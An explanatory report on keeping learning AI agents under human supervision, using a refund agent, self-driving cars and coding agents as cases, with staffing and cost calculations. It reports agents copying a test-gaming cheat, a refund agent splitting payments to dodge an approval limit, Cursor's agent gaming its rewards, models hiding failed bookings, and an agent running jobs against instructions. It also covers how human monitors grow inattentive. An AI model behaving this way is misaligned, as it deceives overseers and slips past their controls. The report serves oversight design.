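One planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Early warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

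Vaid ran most of the experiments with a single OpenAI model and used only programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments involved no training, so it remains unknown whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered an agent's training data. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating can pass between agents through shared code and memory, sometimes continuing after the agent that started it has left the group. Code review reduced the cheating but could also reject honest work.

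Suppose the retailer runs 20 copies of its refund agent, which share a log of past cases. One copy splits a refund to avoid the approval limit, and the case is logged as successfully closed. A supervisor notices and blocks that copy the next time it tries. The other 19 can still read the log, and if they behaved like Vaid's agents, about 18 of them would split refunds too. Refund agents may well behave differently, but the supervisor can't assume that correcting one copy has solved the problem.

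She therefore needs the power to change the shared log as well as stop an agent. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and sending warnings before that happens. The retailer could keep each refund case out of the log until a separate check has added up all payments on the order. It could also delete rejected cases from the log, though Vaid has not yet tested whether this stops the spread. Speed also matters, because other agents may read a bad example before a person does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

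### Releasing an update and taking it back

Whatever legal rules apply, the retailer needs a way to stop a bad update before it reaches every customer. If it retrains the agent each Friday, for example, it should hold back the new version and first test it on a fixed set of, say, 500 old requests with known correct decisions, which it never uses for training. The set should include past failures, such as worn soles and split refunds, and pairs of complaints that differ only in how angry the customer sounds.

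The head of customer service then reads the cases that the new version decided differently from the old one. She should be able to refuse the update even if it scores well, since OpenAI's testers noticed something that did not show up in the company's numbers. Naming one person also prevents each team from assuming that another has checked.

If she approves, the new version could handle 5% of requests for a week, with clerks still approving large payouts. At 2,000 requests a week, that is only 100 cases. If the update raised the rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%, the trial would still have a 13% chance of showing none. The retailer would need about 2,300 requests handled by each version to detect such a rise reliably. A small trial can reveal a major fault, but a business of this size has to rely on its fixed cases to find subtler ones.

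Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for updating Composer, a coding agent that learns from live use. The system turns users' responses into rewards, trains a new version and runs it through a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it. In a comparison test among users, the updated agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

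Cursor also reports two faults in its rewards. At first the system discarded any attempt in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Later, the agent began asking questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Staff saw through monitoring that it was editing less, so they changed the reward.

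Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This is plausible when code visibly fails, but less so when users can't see the fault, as with the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Cursor's account also doesn't mention anyone with the power to refuse an update, or any procedure for returning to an earlier version.

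Meta's procedure was slower and included more human checks. Each new version of its chat characters had to pass automated tests and a review by people trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Meta then typically sent about 10% of traffic to each of the new and old versions for seven days. Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce up to 33 newer versions in that time, so an organisation that updates this often has to rely mainly on automated tests.

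Meta's twelfth version failed in the trials, where users engaged with it 2.9% less deeply than with its predecessor. There had been a warning sign. Meta's reward model scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and Meta afterwards treated a rate above 65% as suspicious. But the trials measured engagement, so they could not show whether a more engaging character was good for its users.

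To be able to undo an update, the retailer should save dated copies of the agent's notes and the shared log, along with the policy, reward model and instructions for each version. If it restores only the old policy, the agent can pick up the same behaviour again from bad examples still in the notes and log. The retailer also has to remove or correct the feedback that caused the problem, or next Friday's training may teach the agent the same behaviour again.

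## Can supervisors stay attentive?

People can watch an agent closely for a while, especially if they often have to step in. But as the agent learns, its supervisors have less to do and become more likely to miss the mistakes that remain. When one in 50 of the refund agent's decisions is a harmful payout, the clerks have about 40 to catch each week, but when the rate falls to one in 5,000, they have only one to catch about every two and a half weeks.

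### Watching for something that rarely happens

Speakers at Langer and colleagues' seminar pointed out that many supposedly new problems of supervising AI are familiar from older machines. One is staying attentive, which researchers first studied in radar operators who watched mostly blank screens during the Second World War. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the first major experiments to 1948, when Mackworth showed that people become less likely to notice brief signals the longer they watch.

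In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) had people watch dots move towards an object in the middle of a screen. If a dot failed to turn away in time, the viewer had to press a button to prevent a collision. Half of the relevant dots failed to turn in one version of the task, compared with only 6% in the other. Each version took about 30 minutes.

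When half the dots failed to turn, viewers improved with practice, missing 29% of the failures in the first two minutes and about 17% later on. When failures were rare, the share they missed rose from 40% to as much as 76%. The 76% is uncertain because the rare version had only two failures in each two-minute block. But from the fourth block onwards, after about six minutes of watching, viewers clearly missed a larger share of failures in the rare version.

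Detection declines less when a problem is easy to see. In another experiment that Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite, detection of high-contrast targets fell from 97% to 93% in ten minutes, while detection of faint ones fell from 95% to 83%. A clerk reviewing refunds also has more reason to pay attention than a volunteer watching dots. But a harmful payout that occurs once in 5,000 decisions is 300 times rarer than the targets in the dot experiment, which had a rate of 6%.

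Researchers disagree about why people report fewer problems the longer they watch. Some think watching uses up a person's capacity for attention, and others think boredom lets the mind wander. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, describes a third view, that people still see problems but become more reluctant to report them.

An auditor can check whether a clerk has become reluctant to block payouts by looking at how often she blocks harmless ones. Suppose she starts her shift by blocking 80% of harmful payouts and 5% of harmless ones, and later blocks only 60% of the harmful ones. If she now blocks about 1.3% of the harmless ones, the standard model, signal detection theory, implies that she can tell the two apart as well as before but wants stronger evidence before she acts. Her manager could then reassure her that a needless block will not count against her.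 If she still blocks 5% of the harmless ones, she is noticing less and probably needs a rest or a different task.

### Agreeing with an agent that is usually right

Automation bias is partly a sensible response to a good system. Suppose the agent makes the right decision 98% of the time, and a clerk working alone does so 95% of the time. She will be right more often if she copies the agent. But the retailer employs her to catch the agent's mistakes, and if she copies it she will catch none of them.

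People sometimes defer even when they know better, as many participants did with the single AI adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. That adviser was trying to persuade them, so an agent that only states its decision might have less influence.

Seeing the agent's decision first also makes people more likely to agree with it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced software developers also take shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss a fault.

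### When approval becomes a reflex

Frequent requests for approval can lead people to "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to act. This does not prove that they were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do object to some kinds of request, though they may also reject a plan just because they want something different.

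Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research firm, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the system replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people.

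The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the figures to argue for an automatic check that replaces most approvals, so it had a commercial reason to make human review look bad. But even if people at work stopped four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost half of them.

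Many users avoid some approval requests by writing rules that let commands run automatically. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and many of these rules allow almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of people using its coding agent inside the company allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. OpenAI adds that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

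### Does supervising make people worse at it?

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automatic system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. For example, a clerk who spends a year approving the agent's decisions may not judge a single damaged boot herself. When the agent passes her a case it can't handle, that case is likely to be harder than the ones she used to practise on.

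*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate work to an agent get less practice in looking for evidence and doubting an answer, and that newcomers may never acquire these skills. The paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment, and some of its claims have much better support than others.

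Decades of research show that people are poor at monitoring reliable systems. The evidence for loss of skill is newer and less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 study that reports signs of skill loss among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. That study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the result. They also cite brain recordings that show weaker connections between brain areas in people who write essays with AI, but the recordings do not show whether those people would miss an agent's mistake. It is reasonable to infer, but not established, that people who supervise agents will lose skill in the same way.

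Mitchell and colleagues also infer that tired supervisors could change what a learning agent does. Suppose the refund agent can explain a decision in full, including any doubts, or in one confident sentence. An alert clerk approves 60% of the full explanations and 50% of the confident sentences, while a tired clerk approves 80% and 95%. If clerks are tired during a fifth of their reviews, they approve 64% of full explanations and 59% of confident sentences, so training on approvals favours full explanations. If they are tired during half of their reviews, the figures are 70% and 72.5%, and training favours the confident sentence, which gives clerks less to read and less reason to think.

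Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop in which an agent makes its supervisors less careful and then learns from their carelessness. They offer no measurements of the complete loop, but parts of it have occurred separately. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, for instance, models trained on users' approval learned to hide failed bookings.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often while a long plan is under way. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which is some, though not strong, evidence that people adapt.

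### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

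The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her. Uber had designed the software not to use emergency braking when it would only soften a crash, and relied on the driver to take over.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

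This driver appeared well qualified. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. She was not worn out either, since the NTSB ruled out fatigue and the show was already playing when the trip began. She had probably learned from many uneventful trips that the car could drive without her help. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

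Uber had removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to test more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and the driver now had to record them. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

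A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's braking switched on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited drivers, who could previously drive for up to ten hours, to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break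 after two.

The NTSB considered the second person and the new camera a start, but did not measure whether they made drivers more attentive. The shorter shifts would probably not have prevented this crash, since the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, but a colleague in the next seat or a chime might have.

### Giving supervisors a job they can do

The most promising remedy is to ask people for fewer, better-chosen decisions. Suppose ten of the retailer's 2,000 weekly requests would lead to harmful payouts. A clerk who reviews everything is looking for one case in 200. If a filter sends her only 100 suspicious requests, including nine of the ten harmful ones, she is looking for about one in 11. She might then catch eight of the nine, compared with five of the ten if she reviewed everything. The tenth would go through without review, so an auditor would still have to sample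 the requests the filter lets past.

Grouping related actions can also help. A clerk who approves six $100 payments separately may not notice anything wrong, but she probably will if they appear on one screen under the same order. For the largest payouts, she could also record her own judgment before seeing the AI's, as suggested for raters. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced their reliance on it. People may like such systems less, and deciding independently takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve this step for costly decisions.

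Shifts have to be very short to prevent the decline in vigilance. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. Uber's break after two hours may reduce tiredness, but it comes too late to prevent most of this decline. Refund clerks could change tasks every 20 minutes. Changing the supervisor of a moving car or robot that often would be harder, because the new person needs time to understand what is happening.

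The clerks could handle some requests entirely by themselves between periods of watching. This keeps them in practice, and in the dot experiment people got better instead of worse when they had to act often. If the retailer set aside 5% of its requests for this, the clerks would decide 100 cases a week without the agent. Their decisions would also provide new demonstrations for training the agent and a standard to check it against. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work but don't say how much a person needs to stay competent, so the retailer would have to test its clerks from time to time.

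### Planted errors and monitoring

The retailer can check whether its clerks are paying attention by planting mistakes for them to catch, much as control items test raters. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, in a non-binding guide to human oversight under EU law. In one example, an insulin pump's software recommends an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

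Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a change of task or more training. They cite research on airport security, where a similar method adds images of threats to X-rays of baggage. AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, before release or during training, because in live use they could cause real ones. Such a test shows whether a doctor can recognise a bad dose when she is at her best, but not whether she would notice one at the end of a long afternoon.

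Planting test cases in live work can be safe when software controls the outcome. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the request changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. The retailer could cancel every planted payout automatically, whatever the clerk decides. It would also have to keep these cases out of the training data, or the agent could learn from a clerk's mistaken approval. Safety drivers need to be tested on a closed track or in a simulator, because nobody can cancel a planted hazard in front of a moving car.

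An organisation can also monitor how supervisors work. IMDA suggests tracking override rates and review times. Mitchell and colleagues would also check whether harder cases take longer and whether supervisors ask for more information when more is at stake. These signs are cheap to collect, but supervisors can easily fake them. If the retailer flags every review shorter than ten seconds, some clerks will wait ten seconds before they click.

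Planted errors and monitoring can give supervisors more work and make them feel distrusted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Clerks who fear missing a planted error may also block more honest customers. The added worry could make tired supervisors do their job worse.

The extra work need not be large. If the retailer planted one case for every 50 real requests, the clerks would have 40 more cases a week, which would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. The distrust is harder to address. It would help if the retailer told clerks in advance that some cases are planted, counted needless blocks as well as misses, and used the results to change shifts and workloads instead of to punish people. Uber described its new cameras as a coaching tool, but the alerts went to the driver's supervisor,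 so drivers had some reason to be wary.

Without such a test, the retailer would be relying on its clerks without knowing whether they are paying attention. If they catch 34 of the 40 planted cases, their true detection rate for cases like these is probably between 71% and 93%. If they catch only six, even after the retailer has shortened their shifts and cut the number of requests, it should stop treating their approval as protection. It could then set a payment limit that the agent can't exceed.

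## How many supervisors are needed, and what do they cost?

One supervisor can look after several agents if each works alone most of the time and stops when it needs help. Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for 18 minutes on average and then needs a person for two minutes. Each 20-minute cycle takes up two minutes of the supervisor's time, so she can serve at most

(18 + 2) / 2 = 10 robots

Robotics researchers call this ceiling the fan-out, and it falls quickly when agents need more help. Robots that have just started learning might manage only three minutes alone before needing two minutes of help, and one person could then supervise at most (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 of them. An organisation therefore needs the most supervisors at the start of training, and may need them again after an update that makes the agent worse.

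### Why ten robots are too many for one person

One supervisor could serve ten robots without delay only if they asked for help in turn, like patients with appointments. In practice they ask at random, so sometimes three need her at once and sometimes none do. She can't save up her idle minutes for the busy periods, so a queue forms. If u is the share of her time that requests take up, queueing theory gives the average wait before she reaches a request as

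u / (1 − u) × handling time

Seven robots take up 70% of her time, and the average wait is 0.7 / 0.3 × 2 = 4.7 minutes. Nine robots take up 90%, and the wait is 0.9 / 0.1 × 2 = 18 minutes. Two more robots almost quadruple the wait because they leave her much less spare time to clear a backlog.

The formula assumes that most requests are quick and a few take much longer. If every request took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. The formula also overstates waits when there are only a few agents, because an agent that is already waiting can't make another request. The last column of the table allows for this.

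| Robots | Share of her time (u) | Average wait by the formula | Average wait if waiting robots make no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| 7 | 70% | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | 4.0 minutes |

With ten robots, more than three-quarters of requests would still arrive while the supervisor was busy with another robot. A four-minute wait does no harm if the robot is standing in an empty aisle, but it could if the robot is blocking a fire exit. The simple formula is right for the refund agent, because customers keep sending requests however many are already waiting. But if a clerk takes 30 seconds per case and is busy 90% of the time, customers would wait four and a half minutes on average, which hardly matters for a refund.

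Both calculations assume that the agents run into trouble independently. If the warehouse lights fail and all ten robots stop at once, the last one waits 18 minutes. Learning agents are especially prone to failing together, since copies that receive the same update may all start making the same mistake on the same day.

Sharing a queue shortens the wait. If ten supervisors each have their own robots and are busy 90% of the time, the formula gives an average wait of 18 minutes. If they take requests from a shared queue instead, the average falls to about 1.3 minutes, because a request waits only when all ten are busy. A large organisation can therefore keep its supervisors busier than a small one can without making agents wait longer.

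None of this applies if supervisors have to notice problems themselves, because they then have to watch the agents all the time. The operator in Zheng and colleagues' experiment supervised four robots, but an AI agent checked the robots' progress.

### From one driver per car to one assistant for 43

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of supervision decreasing as an agent improves. In early testing, each car had at least one trained driver behind the wheel, as Uber's test cars did in Tempe.

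Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since moved to sharing each remote assistant among many vehicles. According to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles, or somewhat fewer vehicles if some of the fleet is parked or charging.

These assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, and it can reject the information or advice it gets back. Some requests are only about whether the cabin is clean or empty, while others are for a way around an obstacle. After answering, the assistant returns to a shared pool to wait for the next request from any car. The figure of 43 therefore does not mean that one person can watch 43 cars.

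Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of cover a week. The cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride gets at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. The true figure must be lower, because assistants spend some of that time waiting and some of them deal with collisions and the police.

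### What the companies would not disclose

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how their remote staff work. All seven companies refused to disclose how often those staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough people. Markey also asked for any policies on how many vehicles one person may handle, but May Mobility called that information confidential. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) lists the subjects that the self-driving truck company's policies cover but gives no ratio. Aurora said only that how often staff help "varies".

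In its letter to Markey, Waymo argued that the number of requests is not material to how well its cars drive. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, and they keep driving in the meantime. Waymo also said that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and that it plans staffing from detailed figures for each city and time of day. This is a reasonable defence of the cars' driving, since a cautious car may request help it doesn't need. But it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish the number of requests that people answer, which outsiders would need to judge the staffing.

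Every company also claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office casts doubt on this by citing a case the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo car acted on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that the software will not always catch an assistant's mistake, so a company can't rely on it to make up for hurried or poorly trained assistants.

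The investigation also found that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not a US one. Messages between a car and these assistants take about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. Waymo says a mix of locations helps it provide service around the clock. Staff in Asia can cover the American night during their own day, and they presumably cost less. Markey's office regards the arrangement as an unnecessary risk. Unfamiliarity with American road rules could matter more than the extra tenth of a second, which makes little difference to advice for a stopped car.

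Remote assistance can also contribute to learning, as Motional told Markey that the routes its staff review can become training data. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but by 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. Staff who had trained mainly on such obstacles would now face mostly other problems, though the total number of requests may not have fallen.

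### California's rules for testing

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require companies to reduce supervision of autonomous vehicles in stages. A company must first test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The law firm Covington puts the total before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle.

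For a light vehicle, the first phase is not expensive to supervise. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the 50,000-mile minimum takes 2,500 hours, or $75,000 for one driver at an assumed $30 an hour. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours. Completing the minimum is little evidence of safety by itself. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the company could be 95% confident only that such crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. This is presumably one reason the DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

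California DMV's *Express Terms*, the draft text of the regulations, sets out who may supervise. A test driver must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured someone. She must also have no convictions for drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years. Her training has to cover what the system can and can't do, taught partly behind the wheel by an experienced driver, and how to recover from hazardous situations. The training must also match her experience to the maturity of the technology, so a company shouldn't put a novice in its least reliable car.

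The draft sets similar driving-record requirements for remote drivers, who can steer or brake a car from elsewhere. Remote assistants, who only advise the car, need a valid licence. Both must pass training and assessments on the driving system, the tools they use and when to refer a problem to someone else. A company may assign assistants only the kinds of request it has certified them to handle.

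These provisions for remote assistants require the company to tell the DMV how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time, but they set no fixed ratio of people to cars. This makes sense, because the right number depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes to answer. But the public learns little unless the DMV or the company publishes the method.

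The rule that companies must respond to calls from police and other emergency services within 30 seconds has a large effect on staffing. If these calls take two minutes each, one person could answer 95% of them in time only if she were busy for about 6% of her shift. Ten people sharing the calls could meet the same target while busy for about 60% of theirs. Responding quickly therefore requires either a large team or paying people for a lot of time spent waiting.

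### How far the comparison with software goes

A self-driving car has some advantages over many software agents. It can usually slow down or pull over when its software is uncertain, and its makers have spent years training it to detect when it needs help. The people who assist it answer similar questions all day, often within seconds. A person checking a coding agent's thousand-line change may need an hour, which sharply reduces the number of agents one person can supervise.

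Software agents also often fail to ask for help, as leading models did in HiL-Bench. A ratio like Waymo's is therefore defensible only after tests show that the agent asks when it should.

Software is easier to supervise in other ways, since the retailer can hold the refund agent's payments until someone has looked at them. But the retailer can also start 100 more copies of the agent in a minute, while hiring and training people to supervise them takes weeks or months.

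### How much staff time agents take up in an office

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of what happens when the number of agents grows faster than the staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by monitoring the agents and building tools to show what they were doing, which the study calls "meta-work".

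According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, the share of meta-work, such as managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. If that is a share of working hours, an employee with a 40-hour week now spends almost nine hours on it, up from four. According to the same summary, people deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by humans. This is mildly reassuring, but people may have left some mistakes in place because they didn't notice them.

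The summary also reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes instead that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of delays, which would be a much weaker finding. The first reading fits better with Hochstein (2026), who notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working.

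Hochstein also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may be better for supervision if agents wait. An idle coding agent costs little, and a manager who treats the queue as a problem may push people to approve work faster than they can check it. Some of the waiting probably happened while employees were asleep or in meetings. The study measured ordinary work with agents, and supervising agents in training would probably take more time.

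A smaller study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), recorded the supervision one agent needed while it designed an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, and used a written log of the results to plan the next one. During active phases, a person spent about one to two hours a day watching for failures and getting the agent going again when it got stuck.

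At that rate, one person working an eight-hour day could supervise at most four to eight such agents, or perhaps three to five with some slack. The real number might be lower, because the one to two hours exclude the time the researchers spent writing instructions and changing the agent's direction. The estimate also comes from a single run of one agent, and about 90% of the ten weeks went on queues and computation, when there was little to supervise. An agent that acted every few seconds would need far more attention.

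Some of the supervision turned out to be avoidable. When the agent tried to run training on a shared login computer, against its instructions, the researchers added a script that rejected such commands, so nobody had to watch for them anymore. An organisation can reduce its need for supervisors by turning each repeated intervention into a fixed rule where possible.

### Covering one post around the clock

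A week has 168 hours. If each person works 40, keeping one post staffed at all hours takes

168 / 40 = 4.2 people

Aurora gets a similar result with longer shifts. Its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next, which averages 42 hours a week. Four of them can therefore cover one post around the clock, but with no spare hours to cover illness.

In practice, people take leave and breaks and need further training. If each person is away for seven weeks a year and spends 15% of her remaining hours on breaks and training, she is on duty for an average of 40 × 45/52 × 0.85 = 29.4 hours a week, and the post needs 168 / 29.4 = 5.7 people. By the same calculation, Waymo's 70 posts would need about 400 people.

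More generous breaks raise the number further. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its assistants a lunch break and ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. It keeps the cost down by covering less of the day, with shifts between 7:45 a.m. and 6:00 p.m.

New staff also cost money while they train. Motional's training for remote staff takes about 60 days. At $30 an hour, wages for that period are between $10,000 and $14,000 per person, depending on whether the 60 days are calendar or working days.

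### A budget for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer wants a supervisor on duty at all hours while its agent learns. Its 20 raters still compare 10,000 pairs of replies a month, at three minutes each, and the checks add 1,700 judgments. An auditor works 20 hours a week. Supervisors and raters cost $30 an hour, including taxes and benefits, and the auditor costs $45. These rates and times are assumptions, and a real organisation would need to substitute its own.

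| First-year cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor at all hours | 5.7 people × 2,080 hours × $30 | $356,000 |
| Raters | 120,000 comparisons at 3 minutes = 6,000 hours × $30 | $180,000 |
| Double-checking | 20,400 judgments at 3 minutes = 1,020 hours × $30 | $31,000 |
| Auditor | 1,040 hours × $45 | $47,000 |
| Initial training | 26 people × 40 hours × $30 | $31,000 |
| **Total** | | **$645,000** |

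The total excludes software, computing, recruitment, managers' time on the project and the cost of replacing anyone who leaves during the year.

That would be a bad investment for this retailer, which receives about 104,000 refund requests a year. If a clerk needs five minutes per request, handling them all without an agent takes about 8,700 hours and costs $260,000. Supervising and training the agent would cost two and a half times that.

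A much larger retailer would reach the opposite conclusion, because most of these costs don't grow in proportion to the number of requests. If it had ten times as many requests, handling them by hand would cost $2.6 million. It might need a second supervisor on duty, but it could train its agent on the same number of comparisons, so these costs would total about $1 million.

### Which assumption matters most

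Having someone present at all hours adds more to the retailer's budget than anything else. Checking all 2,000 weekly requests takes about 17 hours, so the supervisor would be busy for a tenth of the week. Cutting the post to 40 hours a week would reduce its cost from $356,000 to $85,000.

The time per comparison has the next-largest effect on the total, which rises by $211,000 if raters need six minutes instead of three. Paying supervisors and raters $40 an hour instead of $30 adds about $199,000, while making the auditor full-time adds only $47,000. The retailer should therefore time some real comparisons before it sets the budget, and it would save little by cutting the audit.

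But when the work needs specialists, the hourly rate can matter far more than the night shift. At the $400 an hour that recruiters offered some attorneys, the same 6,000 hours of rating would cost $2.4 million.

If the retailer does need someone there at night, the supervisor could rate replies between cases. Rating and double-checking take about 135 hours a week, and the supervisor has nothing to check for 151. This would save most of the $211,000 cost of separate raters, but it works only if the agent waits for approval before it pays. About six people would supply all the feedback instead of 20, so each person's mistakes would have more influence on the agent, and some of the rating would be done at four in the morning.

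### What a small organisation can do instead

A small retailer can avoid the night shift by not letting the agent pay anyone while the staff are away. The agent can still read complaints and draft decisions for clerks to approve when they arrive. If requests come in evenly, about 760 would be waiting after a weekend, and checking them would take one clerk more than six hours. To shorten Monday's queue, the retailer could let the agent pay small claims overnight, with a fixed limit per order and a fixed total per night to cap the possible loss.

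It can also collect less feedback and use it more carefully. Suppose three clerks compare 1,000 pairs a month and check every decision during office hours, and an outside auditor comes in for one day a month:

| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Checking 2,000 requests a week | $35,000 |
| 1,000 comparisons a month, with double-checking | $21,000 |
| Auditor, 96 hours | $4,000 |
| Training for three clerks | $4,000 |
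| **Total** | **$64,000** |

This is a tenth of the full budget and about a quarter of the cost of handling every request by hand. The agent would learn from a tenth as many comparisons, so it might improve more slowly or never become good enough to be useful. The retailer can reduce that risk by starting with an agent that already handles refunds reasonably well and giving feedback only on the retailer's own policies. Written criteria would also help, since they take less human time than comparisons.

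Updating the agent less often also saves money. If the retailer updates it once a quarter instead of every Friday, clerks can check every decision for two weeks after each update and only a sample for the other eleven. This cuts full checking from 52 weeks a year to eight. The sample still has to be large enough to catch new kinds of fraud, and an error that clerks miss in the first two weeks may last until the next update.

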